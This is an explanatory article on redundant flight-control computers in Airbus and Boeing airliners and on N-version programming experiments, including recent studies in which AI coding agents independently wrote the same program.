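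Airliners haven't flown enough hours to show that their flight controls meet the target failure rate of 1 in a billion per hour. Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours when Traverse and colleagues wrote. If none of those hours had included a catastrophic failure of the flight controls, the record would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 13 million per hour, which is 75 times the target. According to the conference paper *Design for Validation*, Brian Perry, an official at the British authority that certified the A320, admitted that the authority could not fully verify that the aircraft's software had no errors, which he called "not satisfactory" but "a fact of life."

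Regulators deal more directly with physical events that can strike several units at once, which they call particular risks. The usual example is an engine rotor that bursts and throws fragments through the fuselage. The main defence is to keep redundant parts far apart. The A320's designers put its flight control computers in three different places, and ran some of the wiring to the actuators under the floor, some overhead and some through the cargo compartment. They also kept monitoring wires apart from control wires.

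### Computers that shut themselves off

The A320 has five main flight control computers. Two are elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), and three are spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). The elevators on the tail pitch the nose up or down, while the ailerons and spoilers on the wings roll the aircraft. All five computers run at the same time, but each function has one computer in charge and others ready to take over. The aircraft can fly safely on any one of the five.

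Each computer has a command channel and a monitor channel, separated by a bulkhead. Each channel has its own processor, memory, power supply and software. Briere and colleagues describe the channels as two computers placed side by side to make maintenance easier.

The command channel calculates how far a control surface should move and sends the order to its actuator. The monitor channel does its own calculation, compares the result with the command channel's, and checks the surface's position. If the difference exceeds a set threshold for long enough, the channel that detected it opens relays that disconnect the computer from the rest of the aircraft. The monitor can also switch off the valve that lets the computer drive the actuator. The next computer in priority order then takes over, with little or no jerk in the controls because it was already running.

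A disagreement between a computer's two channels doesn't show which one is wrong, so Airbus discards both. Each computer is fail-safe, and the group is fail-operational. This method loses a healthy channel each time, but it needs no vote between computers, so a faulty computer can't help vote out a healthy one.

On the A340-600, the first primary computer normally controls pitch. If it fails, control passes to a second primary computer, then to two secondary computers in turn. Traverse and colleagues say that three computers would meet the safety objectives. Airbus added the fourth so that airlines could take off with one out of order.

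The channels don't run in exact step, so their answers differ slightly even when both are healthy. This led the AFTI/F-16's unsynchronized computers to declare one another failed. Airbus engineers set each threshold by adding up the expected differences from sensor errors, mechanical adjustment and timing. Healthy computers disconnect if the threshold is too narrow, but small errors reach the control surfaces if it is too wide, so the engineers also calculate how errors just below the threshold would affect handling and structural loads.

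A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing, leaving the command channel unchecked. The computers therefore test themselves whenever the aircraft is powered up, which happens at least once a day. If each channel failed once in 10,000 hours, the rate in Lala and Harper's example, and every monitor failure were silent, a monitor tested every 24 hours would be out of action for about 0.12% of the time on average. The command channel would then fail without a working monitor roughly 1.2 times in 10 million hours, or 120 times as often as the 10⁻⁹ target allows. If every such case were catastrophic, meeting the target would require fewer than 1 in 120 monitor failures to be silent.

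### Two makers, four programs

Disconnecting a faulty computer helps little if the one that takes over has the same fault, as the loss of Ariane 501 showed. Airbus therefore used different hardware and software in the ELACs and SECs. Thomson-CSF, a French electronics company, built the ELACs around a Motorola 68010 processor. Two other French companies, SFENA and Aerospatiale, built the SECs around an Intel 80186. The command and monitor channels of each type also run different software, so the ELACs and SECs use four different programs in total.

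The ELAC's monitor runs a different program, so if an error in the command program would drive an elevator the wrong way, the monitor should disagree and disconnect the computer. The SECs differ from the ELACs, so they should keep working if an error shuts down both ELACs.

The programs also differ in what they do. The ELACs contain the sophisticated control laws, the formulas that turn the pilot's inputs into surface movements while keeping the aircraft stable and within safe limits. The SECs contain only simple control laws, which Traverse and colleagues argue makes them more robust. This design is also close to Prokop's advice that a backup should have its own requirements, since an error in the ELAC's specification won't necessarily appear in the SEC's.

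The difference between the command and monitor channels is smaller. *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers* (Yeh, 2016), a set of slides by a Boeing engineer, lists the programming languages used on the A330 and A340. The primary computers used assembler, a language close to machine code, for the command channel and PL/M for the monitor, while the secondary computers used assembler and Pascal. But Airbus generated much of the primary software automatically from diagrams that specify each function. Briere and colleagues explain that the code-generation tool had a separate translator for each channel. An error by one translator would affect only its own channel, but an error in a shared diagram would affect both.

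The tool also shared parts with the one that generated code for Airbus's simulators. Briere and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the simulators test something closer to the real program. But a fault in the shared parts could be present in both the simulator and the aircraft, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

Keeping the hardware dissimilar became harder as the number of component suppliers fell, because two teams choosing parts independently were increasingly likely to choose some of the same ones. Airbus responded by having the teams agree in advance to use different components.

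Traverse and colleagues say that experience has fully justified the use of two kinds of computer. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose until both ELACs stopped. A batch of those computers contained a component whose operating range did not quite match the specification. On one A340 flight, an unusual hardware failure in a single component trapped the logic of all three primary computers until a reset cleared it. In both cases the other kind of computer was still available. Neither case involved a programming error, so the cases support using different hardware more than they support writing four programs.

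A dissimilar computer can take over only the functions its designers gave it. When an A330 lost all three primary computers as it landed at Taipei in 2020, its two secondary computers, which were of a different design, did not keep the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic braking working.

### Nine processors and a middle value

Boeing's 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner, uses voting at two levels. Yeh (1998), in *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*, describes a design centred on triple redundancy for all hardware, covering the computers, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths. The aircraft has three primary flight computers (PFCs), each with three processing units called lanes.

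Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, describes how a pilot's command moves the control surfaces. Sensors on the control column, wheel and pedals send signals to four units called actuator control electronics (ACEs), which turn the signals into numbers and put them on three data buses. Each PFC reads the numbers, combines them with data about the aircraft's speed and motion, and calculates where every control surface should go. The ACEs convert the results into the electrical signals that drive the actuators.

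The first comparison happens inside each PFC. All three lanes do the same calculation, but only one, the master lane, transmits the result. If a lane's output is wrong, the other two exclude it. The PFC then continues with two lanes, and another lane failure shuts it down, according to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal.

In the second comparison, each PFC compares its command for an actuator with those of the other two and takes the middle one. If the three commands for an elevator were 3.0, 3.1 and 12 degrees, every PFC would send 3.1 without first identifying the faulty PFC. As on the Shuttle, this works only if all the PFCs receive the same three values, which a Byzantine fault could prevent.

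The Shuttle's final vote took place at the actuators, which pushed against one another until the majority won. The 777 also has two or three actuators on each main surface, all powered at once, but Boeing treated any opposing forces between them as a problem because they would twist the surface. Pressure sensors measure how hard each actuator is pushing, and the PFCs adjust the commands until the difference disappears.

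The extra lanes also let airlines delay repairs instead of cancelling flights. FlightGlobal reports the 777 can fly indefinitely with one of its nine lanes out of order. Bartley says it can fly for ten days with two lanes out, as long as they are in different PFCs, and for one day with a whole PFC out.

Each PFC has three different sets of microprocessors, according to FlightGlobal, so Bartley's description of the nine lanes as identical can be true only of the work they do. Lala and Harper, writing while the aircraft was still in development, name the processors as the Motorola 68040, the Intel 80486 and the AMD 29050. Because every PFC has one of each, a design flaw in one type would remove one lane from each PFC, and all three PFCs would keep working on their other two lanes. A flaw that also shut down a second type would stop all three.

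### Why the 777 runs one program

Boeing first planned more diversity than Airbus had used. The original concept that Lala and Harper describe had 12 processors of three types, each type programmed in a different language (Occam, Ada or C). Boeing later reduced this to nine processors and one language, Ada. The engineers would write a single program, and a different compiler would translate it for each type of processor.

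Lala and Harper record this change but don't give Boeing's reasons, which probably included cost. Three programs need three sets of tests and three sets of corrections whenever the requirements change, and the regulations did not require a manufacturer to write more than one. Briere and colleagues say that Airbus did not treat having separate programs as a reason to do less work on the quality of any of them.

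Separate teams also find it hard to work independently. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a NASA experiment in which teams writing the same program asked an average of 150 questions each about the specification. Whoever answers those questions influences every version, so one wrong answer can put the same fault into all of them. The review also found that separate programmers tend to make similar mistakes. If so, Boeing gave up less protection by going from three programs to one than the numbers suggest, and it could concentrate its testing on one program.

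The remaining diversity protects the 777 against faults in a processor's design or in a compiler. Such a fault would affect one lane in every PFC, and the other two lanes would outvote it. Yeh's 2005 patent application, *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems*, applies the idea to computers with only two lanes. If the lanes use different processors and compilers, the computer is "fail-passive to generic errors", meaning it stops safely when a fault common to all units of one type appears. This design is similar to Airbus's pairing of command and monitor.

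Different compilers don't protect against a mistake in the program itself, because all nine lanes would make the same error and neither comparison would detect it. Prokop traced none of her 55 incidents to a compiler or programming language, but many to missing instructions. By that record, the 777's lanes guard against a rare kind of fault and leave a common kind to careful development and testing. Her survey may understate the risk from compilers, since redundancy could have hidden compiler errors before they caused an incident.

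The A320 is better protected than the 777 against programming mistakes, because a second program checks the first. A mistake shared by the command and monitor channels would still get through, even if it affected only one computer. The computer in charge of a surface does not submit its commands to a vote, so the other four would not correct it. On the 777, if a random failure somehow corrupted all three lanes of one PFC, that PFC's commands would still go through middle-value selection.

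| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 2 ELACs and 3 SECs, with two channels each | 3 PFCs, with three lanes each |
| Control of a surface | One computer, with others ready to take over | All three PFCs, through the middle value |
| Response to a disagreement | The computer disconnects itself | Two lanes exclude the third, and the middle value masks a faulty PFC |
| Types of processor | 2 | 3 |
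| Programs | 4 | 1, translated by different compilers |
| Simplest electronic control | Direct laws | Direct mode in the ACEs |
| Mechanical controls | Horizontal stabilizer and rudder | Stabilizer trim and two spoiler panels |

### Simpler controls underneath

Both aircraft fall back on simpler calculations as equipment fails. The 777's PFCs normally provide protections such as a warning force on the controls near a stall. If they lose too much information, such as all air data, they change to a secondary mode without those protections. Direct mode bypasses the PFCs, and the ACEs read the positions of the pilot's controls and move the surfaces accordingly.

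The aircraft enters direct mode automatically if all three PFCs fail, and the pilots can also select it with a switch. Direct mode doesn't depend on the 777's single flight program, because the ACEs are mainly analog and don't need the PFCs' calculations. If the PFCs kept running but all agreed on a wrong command, the pilots would have to recognize the problem and use the switch, much as the Shuttle's crew had to engage the backup software. The four ACEs are identical, so a design fault in them could affect every electronic mode. Cables would still connect the control wheel to two spoiler panels, and cockpit levers would still adjust the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

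Airbus's control laws also become simpler as sensors fail. The normal laws need data from at least two independent sources that agree. When the computers can no longer compare sources, they use direct laws, which move each surface in proportion to the pilot's stick. Briere and colleagues, who worked for one of the A320's makers, describe mechanical control of its stabilizer and rudder, though Lala and Harper describe the aircraft as having no mechanical backup. Pilots could control pitch with the stabilizer and steer with the rudder, which turns the nose sideways and so makes the aircraft roll. Mechanical control was practical because the designers had kept the aircraft stable enough to fly without constant correction by a computer. They estimated that a less stable design would not have reduced drag much.

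Later Airbus models replaced the mechanical links with separate electronic backups. Yeh's slides show an analog backup module on the A380 and a digital one on the A350. The A350 module takes over if all the primary and secondary computers fail or lose their electrical supply. It has its own generator, driven by one of the hydraulic systems, and controls the elevators, rudder and inboard ailerons. Because it is also digital, it is easier to separate from the main computers than from the design practices used to build them.

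### Bad data that every computer accepted

Neither arrangement gives much protection if the computers receive the same bad information. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Australia to Malaysia had a serious upset while on autopilot. NASA quotes Australian investigators, who found that a software anomaly had let the air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), which supplies speed and motion data, use data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The PFCs and the autopilot then used the ADIRU's output. Hecht (2008) quotes an FAA directive, apparently about the same event, which attributed the problem to software that used data from failed sensors.

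The accelerometer had a random hardware failure, which the 777 detected, but the software then brought the accelerometer back into use. All the lanes could process its bad data correctly and agree, so having different processors and compilers did not help. Lala and Harper would call such an input congruent but not valid.

Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, had a similar problem on 7 October 2008, and Cousot (2009) quotes the investigators' early account. The aircraft was flying at 37,000 feet when one of its three ADIRUs developed a fault and the autopilot disconnected. The crew flew by hand, but the flight control computers continued to process the faulty unit's data. That data contained random spikes, and the aircraft pitched nose-down twice, losing 650 feet the first time. More than 100 people were injured.

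The Australian Transport Safety Bureau later traced the movements to an algorithm in the primary computers meant to reject bad readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When a reading jumped, the computers ignored it and used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike arrived just as that time ran out, the algorithm could accept it. The computers then responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and pushed the nose down.

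Two of the three ADIRUs were still working. Taking the middle of the three readings at every moment would have discarded each spike, provided the other two readings were correct. The algorithm normally filtered out spikes well and failed only with a particular pattern that its designers had not foreseen. A second team programming the same algorithm would probably have reproduced the weakness, while a team designing its own method might have avoided it.

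On 28 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive on the A320 family's ELACs after an A320 briefly pitched down without a command while its autopilot remained engaged. EASA cited Airbus's preliminary view that a malfunctioning ELAC might have contributed, and warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected ELACs before the next flight, which on most aircraft meant returning to an earlier version of the software.

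Radiation usually corrupts one computer at a time, but thousands of aircraft were exposed because they used the same vulnerable version of the ELAC. If corrupted data did move the elevator, the command and monitor channels failed to stop it before the aircraft pitched down. The dissimilar SECs could have taken over only after the ELAC had disconnected.

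## Do separately written programs fail independently? The N-version experiments

The A320's four flight control programs guard against a programming mistake only if they don't all go wrong on the same input. The general method is called N-version programming. N teams separately write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. Chen and Avizienis proposed it in 1978 as the software counterpart of redundant hardware. If the versions fail independently, the formula for triple modular redundancy also applies to software faults.

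*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) lists what people hoped to gain by running several separately written versions of a program. Each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, so it would need less testing, and one proposal was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. Another was to run two versions on huge numbers of test inputs and assume both were right whenever they agreed. The Airbus A310 already had two programs for the slats and flaps on its wings, and a Swedish railway system near Gothenburg turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed. These plans and systems all relied on separately written programs rarely making the same mistake on the same input, and nobody had yet designed an experiment to test this.

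### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, asked students in graduate and final-year classes to write part of a simple anti-missile system, a task that originally came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 simulated radar echoes as points in two dimensions. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, combines the answers by rules that vary from case to case, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. For each input it produces 241 true-or-false values, made up of a 15-by-15 grid and a list of 15 intermediate results, plus the launch decision. A single wrong value counted as a failure.

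Nine students in Virginia and 18 in California each wrote a version in Pascal. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another but let them consult textbooks and mathematicians, as separate companies might. They answered questions only by email, and if a question exposed a flaw in the specification, they sent the correction to everyone. An earlier trial at the Research Triangle Institute had revealed ambiguities in the specification, so they had rewritten it. They also supplied a standard function for comparing numbers, because small rounding differences had made correct programs appear to fail in that trial.

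The students debugged their programs on 15 worked examples and tests of their own. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program, since a common set would have removed the same faults from every version. They then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs, using 15 computers between May and September 1984. They compared the answers with those of a 28th "gold" program that had already run on several million test cases. Each input represented an unusual radar event, and if one occurred every ten minutes, a million would correspond to about 20 years of operation.

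Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of inputs. The average version failed on 702 inputs in a million. The worst, version 22, failed on 9,656 in a million and accounted for just over half of all the failures. A program that fails that often still has about a 14% chance of passing 200 random tests.

### Ten times too many coincidences

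A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input. Some will happen by luck even if the versions are independent, so Knight and Leveson first worked out how many to expect. Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the versions' failure rates. Under independence, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability P₁ that exactly one version fails is the sum, over all 27 versions, of the probability that that version fails and the other 26 do not. The probability of a coincident failure is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. For failure rates this small, that probability nearly equals the sum, over the 351 possible pairs, of the product of the two versions' failure rates.

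The failure counts that Knight and Leveson published lead to about 127 expected coincidences in a million inputs. A reanalysis in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on a software engineering blog, arrives at the same number. The experiment produced 1,255. If the versions had been independent, the count would have varied around 127 with a standard deviation of about 11, so the observed number was about 100 standard deviations too high. (Knight and Leveson give z = 100.51 and needed only 2.33 to reject independence at the 99% level.)

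| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

In the lower rows, three or more versions failed on 704 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, the chance of seeing even one such input would have been below one half.

Every common fault that Knight and Leveson identified involved versions from both universities, which is evidence against the idea that the faults came from habits students picked up in the same classes. Version 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and versions 12 and 14, both from California, failed on all 71 too. If versions 7 and 12 failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.03. A majority vote among these three programs would have failed at least as often as version 7 alone.

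Most groups of three did better than that. The table implies that a randomly chosen group of three would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, about one-nineteenth as many as the average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one input in a million, roughly 640 times fewer than the average single version. In the beta-factor model, it is as if about 5% of each version's failures came from a cause that all the versions shared.

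### The same mistake in different programs

The 27 programs contained 45 faults, and about half of those involved two or more programs. One of these shared faults was a geometry mistake. Several of the 15 conditions require the program to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A natural method is to pick one point, draw lines from it to the other two, and measure the angle between them. If the three points are in line, the angle is 0 degrees when the chosen point is at one end and 180 degrees when it is in the middle. More than one student tested for 0 degrees but forgot 180.

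The effects differed because the students had built the test into different algorithms. The omission made one of these programs fail on 231 inputs and another on only 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those. The students had left a case out of their reasoning. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which was clear on the point.

Programs that shared a fault did not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. Angles of 0.0010 and 0.0012 radians differ by a fifth, but their cosines differ by only about two parts in 10 million, so a comparison of limited precision may treat them as equal. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it caused two or more of them to fail on the same input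 only eight times.

In a 1990 analysis of the same programs, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that even apparently different logical errors could produce correlated failures, because certain inputs were difficult in several parts of the problem. Comparing the source code of two versions is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will fail together.

Ordinary slips usually affected only one program. In one version, a student typed y[i] where y[j] belonged, and the program failed 1,297 times. Another student forgot to set a function's return value along one path, so the function returned whatever was in memory. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and testing might catch most such slips and leave behind the misconceptions that people share. If so, testing each version thoroughly would improve all of them but raise the proportion of the remaining faults that they had in common.

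Knight and Leveson tested one problem with small programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and they did not know whether their result would extend to others. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it doesn't work. They advised against using it in life-critical systems until there was more evidence.

### The critics and the reply

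Algirdas Avizienis and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected to the experiment over several years. They mainly complained that the Virginia and Irvine students had not practised N-version programming, which to them meant a disciplined development process with its own rules for specification, communication and testing. Avizienis called the students' method a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied publicly in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after their results first appeared.

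They had the stronger argument about the quality of the programs. In their reply, they compare the published failure rates of five experiments, three of them by the UCLA group.

| Experiment | Versions | Test inputs | Average failure rate of one version | Average failure rate of three with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |
| Chen (UCLA) | 7 | 32 | Not reported | 0.10 |
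| Kelly (UCLA) | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Avizienis and colleagues, flight control (UCLA) | 6 | 1,000 | Not reported | Not reported |
| NASA, four universities | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |

Knight and Leveson granted that Kelly may have deliberately chosen difficult inputs, so his rates may not be comparable with theirs. But neither he nor anyone else at UCLA had tested for independence. Avizienis and Lyu reported that identical faults were rare in their flight control study. They found one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, and another among the five revealed by later testing. However, a voter compares outputs, and different faults can make programs fail on the same input.

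Joseph called an acceptance test of 200 cases completely unacceptable for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 cases were meant only to screen out unusable versions. They kept the number small to avoid removing the faults they wanted to study. They also cited a study of eight versions in which Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures, perhaps because people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

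Another objection, from Joseph, was that the vote goes wrong only if a majority of versions give the same wrong answer. If three versions give three different answers, the voter has no majority and produces no output. Knight and Leveson answered that producing no output is also a failure, since otherwise a program could be perfectly reliable by stopping every time it ran. Joseph's objection has some merit for systems that can stop safely, such as the Swedish signals, but not for an aircraft in flight. Voting separately on each of the 241 values, which can let versions with different errors correct one another, produced results identical to the original ones.

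The critics also thought that a six-page specification and a few hundred lines of code left little room for the programs to differ. The specification for their own flight control project was 64 pages long. According to the reply, the extra pages dictated algorithms, variables and data structures, and the UCLA researchers had themselves concluded that part of their specification was too detailed. Programs that follow the same prescribed design would rarely disagree, so comparing them would reveal few faults. Avizienis and his colleagues wanted a specification precise enough for versions to exchange intermediate results and repair one another, but that precision makes the versions more alike.

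Nobody in the dispute had evidence about professional programmers. All of the university experiments used students, and the UCLA group's advantage was that its students worked in pairs for pay over a summer. Knight and Leveson mention that an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that failed together with those of a Virginia student who had none. One case proves little, but it doesn't support the expectation that experience brings independence. The critics conjectured that a better process would remove most shared faults, but this remained untested, and in their reply Knight and Leveson demanded a controlled experiment.

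### Twenty more versions, and a better process

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports a later, larger experiment by a team that included members of both camps, Knight and Kelly. Sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified 20 versions of an aerospace program. The program worked out which of a set of redundant sensors had failed, then estimated acceleration from the rest.

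Half of the 20 versions had no known faults, but as many as five shared one fault. Bishop attributes most of the shared faults to misunderstandings of the specification or of the problem itself. Each team in this project had asked about 150 questions on average. Depending on the operating mode, between 60% and 80% of the groups of three masked every failure, but about one group in ten reduced failures by only a fifth or less. Bishop says the average group was only four times as reliable as a single version, while the rates in Knight and Leveson's table imply a factor of 30. The two figures probably come from different calculations, because he calls his a statistically unbiased estimate from the published results, and the reply appeared before those results were published. With either figure, the versions failed together far too often for their failures to be independent.

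Bishop points out that the anti-missile problem may be close to a worst case for coincident failures, because its specification is full of OR operations, which hide a wrong intermediate value except on certain inputs, and those inputs are the same for every version. NASA's sensor program had little logic of that kind, yet its versions still failed together, sometimes because of two different faults in the part that identified bad sensors. Those faults tended to show when a sensor's status changed, so their bursts of failures coincided.

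Some later evidence favours the critics. In a flight control experiment that Lyu helped to lead at the University of Iowa and Rockwell, the teams followed a refined version of the UCLA process, with strict rules for communication and much heavier acceptance testing. Each team asked 11 questions instead of 150. Seven of the 12 versions had no remaining faults after the first acceptance test, and no fault had appeared in more than two versions during development. The average group of three was about 13 times as reliable as one version, or 58 times if the voter also corrected the internal state of a version that had gone wrong. After a second acceptance test, 11 of the 12 versions were free of faults, so every group of three masked every failure. By then voting could add little, since a version picked at random had an 11 in 12 chance of being free of faults.

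### Whether the vote paid for itself

Hatton argued in the 1990s that several versions can be worth having even when their failures are correlated, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) set out to test this again in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. The 1986 data give Hatton's view limited support, since a 19-fold reduction in failures is a large gain. Independence matters for predicting reliability in advance, but someone who already has three programs needs to know only whether a vote among them works better than using one.

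But few projects have three programs already. N versions cost roughly N times as much as one, so a project could instead spend the same money on a single program. On the 1986 figures, three versions would be the better choice if tripling the effort on one program cut its failures by a factor of less than 19. According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Lui Sha considered this question in a 2001 article, allowing for the limited time every project has, and concluded that one good implementation is almost always better than three with a vote. Knight and Leveson knew of only one university experiment, by Shimeall and Leveson, that had compared N-version programming with other ways of spending the effort.

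Averages are also of limited help to a buyer. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version Design Versus One Good Version*, agree that the known experiments show diverse software to be more reliable "on average" than a single version. But a project gets one particular set of versions, which might be like versions 7, 12 and 14. A 19-fold gain also doesn't help much with the airliner target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Knight and Leveson wrote that nobody had shown N-version programming could guarantee such reliability, and that they knew only of counterexamples.

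### The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

Extra versions have since become much cheaper to produce. A coding agent is an AI model connected to software, called a harness, that lets it write files, run programs and correct its own errors. Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to agents instead of students. They used five harnesses and 23 models, from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to much smaller open models. They asked each model for one program in each of Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. Each agent received the same 15 worked examples and the number-comparison function, but no advice about algorithms.

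Forty-eight of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200-case acceptance test. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, five produced programs that crashed at once, and four produced programs that gave wrong answers. Unlike a student, an agent had no second chance after failing. The researchers then ran the 48 programs on one million random inputs and compared all 241 output values for each input with those of a reference program, which they had checked with its own set of 82 tests.

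Twenty-seven of the programs never failed, a much higher share than the students' six out of 27. If the rest had failed independently, about 115 coincident failures would be expected in the million inputs, but there were 429. That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times in 1986, but the lower ratio does not mean that the agents were more independent. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, which greatly raises the number of coincidences expected even if failures are independent. Within a single language, where the expected numbers were much smaller, the ratio ranged from 17 for Python to 155 for Pascal. The Shape of Code post gives somewhat different counts for each language, also far above the numbers expected under independence.

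Most of the shared failures came from using the wrong circle to test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Three of the 15 conditions depend on this test, and the mistake was concentrated in two of them. The correct test uses the minimum enclosing circle, the smallest one that contains all three points. Many programs used the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two are the same if the triangle has no angle greater than 90 degrees, but a flat triangle has a very large circumcircle. For example, a circle of radius 1 contains the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. If the given radius is 2, the points fit, but a program with this fault reports that they do not.

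Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. This seems right for a smaller group of failures, in which two reasonable ways of computing an angle gave different answers after rounding. The circle mistake looks more like the students' omission of the 180-degree case, since the specification was clear and the programs solved a slightly different problem.

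Programs often failed on the same inputs even when they were written in different languages or by different agents. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, 81 of 146 pairs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different agents helped a little: 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%).

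### How much the triples gained

The researchers then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three among the 48 programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

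The averages make the gain look larger than it was for most programs, because the worst program alone accounted for 56% of all single-program failures. A vote easily overrides a program that is wrong where the others are right, and it did so here, since no group failed on more than 419 inputs. But most of the groups that failed did so on about 419 inputs, which suggests that they shared a single set of bad inputs.

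We can estimate from the published totals how many programs shared that set. If 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, the 5,406 groups that include at least two of the 18 would fail on those inputs. If one other pair of programs also shared about ten failing inputs of its own, the 46 groups containing that pair would fail too. That gives 5,452 failing groups and a mean of 130.99 failures across all 17,296 groups, and both match the published results.

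On this reconstruction, a program chosen at random had a 37.5% chance of carrying the main fault, and a random group of three had a 31% chance of including at least two programs with it, enough to decide the vote. Voting barely helped because the fault was so common. Triple modular redundancy likewise gives little benefit when each unit has close to a 50% chance of failing. Without the worst program, the remaining 47 would average 173 failures each and groups of three drawn from them about 123, so the improvement from voting would shrink from three-fold to 1.4-fold. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on fewer than one input in a million.

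Voting still helped anyone who could not tell the good programs from the bad. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and even the worst program had a 12% chance. Choosing a good supplier would have helped more. All 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent ran without failing, so any one of them would have failed less often than the average group of three. However, this was known only after the million-input campaign, and the experiment tried each combination of agent, model and language only once, so a second run might have distributed the faults differently.

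### What mixing models and languages added

An experiment on one problem can't show how often a single mistake will dominate. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 problems from programming contests. They avoided problems so easy that nearly every program would be correct or so hard that nearly every program would fail. They asked 12 language models to solve each problem in five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust), using three styles of prompt and taking five samples of each combination. They discarded the programs that failed any of three basic tests, about 41% of the total. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests for each problem and, on average, about 20 more at the limits of the allowed inputs.

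For each pair of programs, the researchers compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected if failures were independent, which is F₁F₂/T when the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests. About 66% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary tests, and about 72% did on boundary cases. The calculation accounts for some programs failing more tests than others, but it assumes that all the tests in each group are equally difficult. If some tests are harder, even programs with nothing else in common will tend to fail the same ones.

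Nogueira and colleagues then simulated voting. A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time on average, compared with 90% for a vote among three programs and 91% for a vote among five. They also calculated how much voting would have helped if the same programs had failed independently, and what share of that improvement the simulated vote achieved.

| How the versions were chosen | Share of the possible gain, three versions | Share of the possible gain, five versions |
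|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| All in one language | 37% | 37% |
| In at least two languages | 44% | 44% |
| All from one style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most. With three versions, it raised the share from 27% to 44%, and all 12 models did better when combined with other models than with more samples of their own. Changing the language added seven percentage points, and changing the prompt added only two or three. Going from three versions to five barely changed the share for mixed models and slightly lowered it when all the versions came from one model.

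The gain from voting depended heavily on the choice of models. Failures overlapped least between GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Voting among versions from those two achieved 59% of the possible gain with three versions and 69% with five. Two weak models could do worse with five versions than with one. Stronger models tended to fail differently from other models, but repeated samples from the same strong model still failed together.

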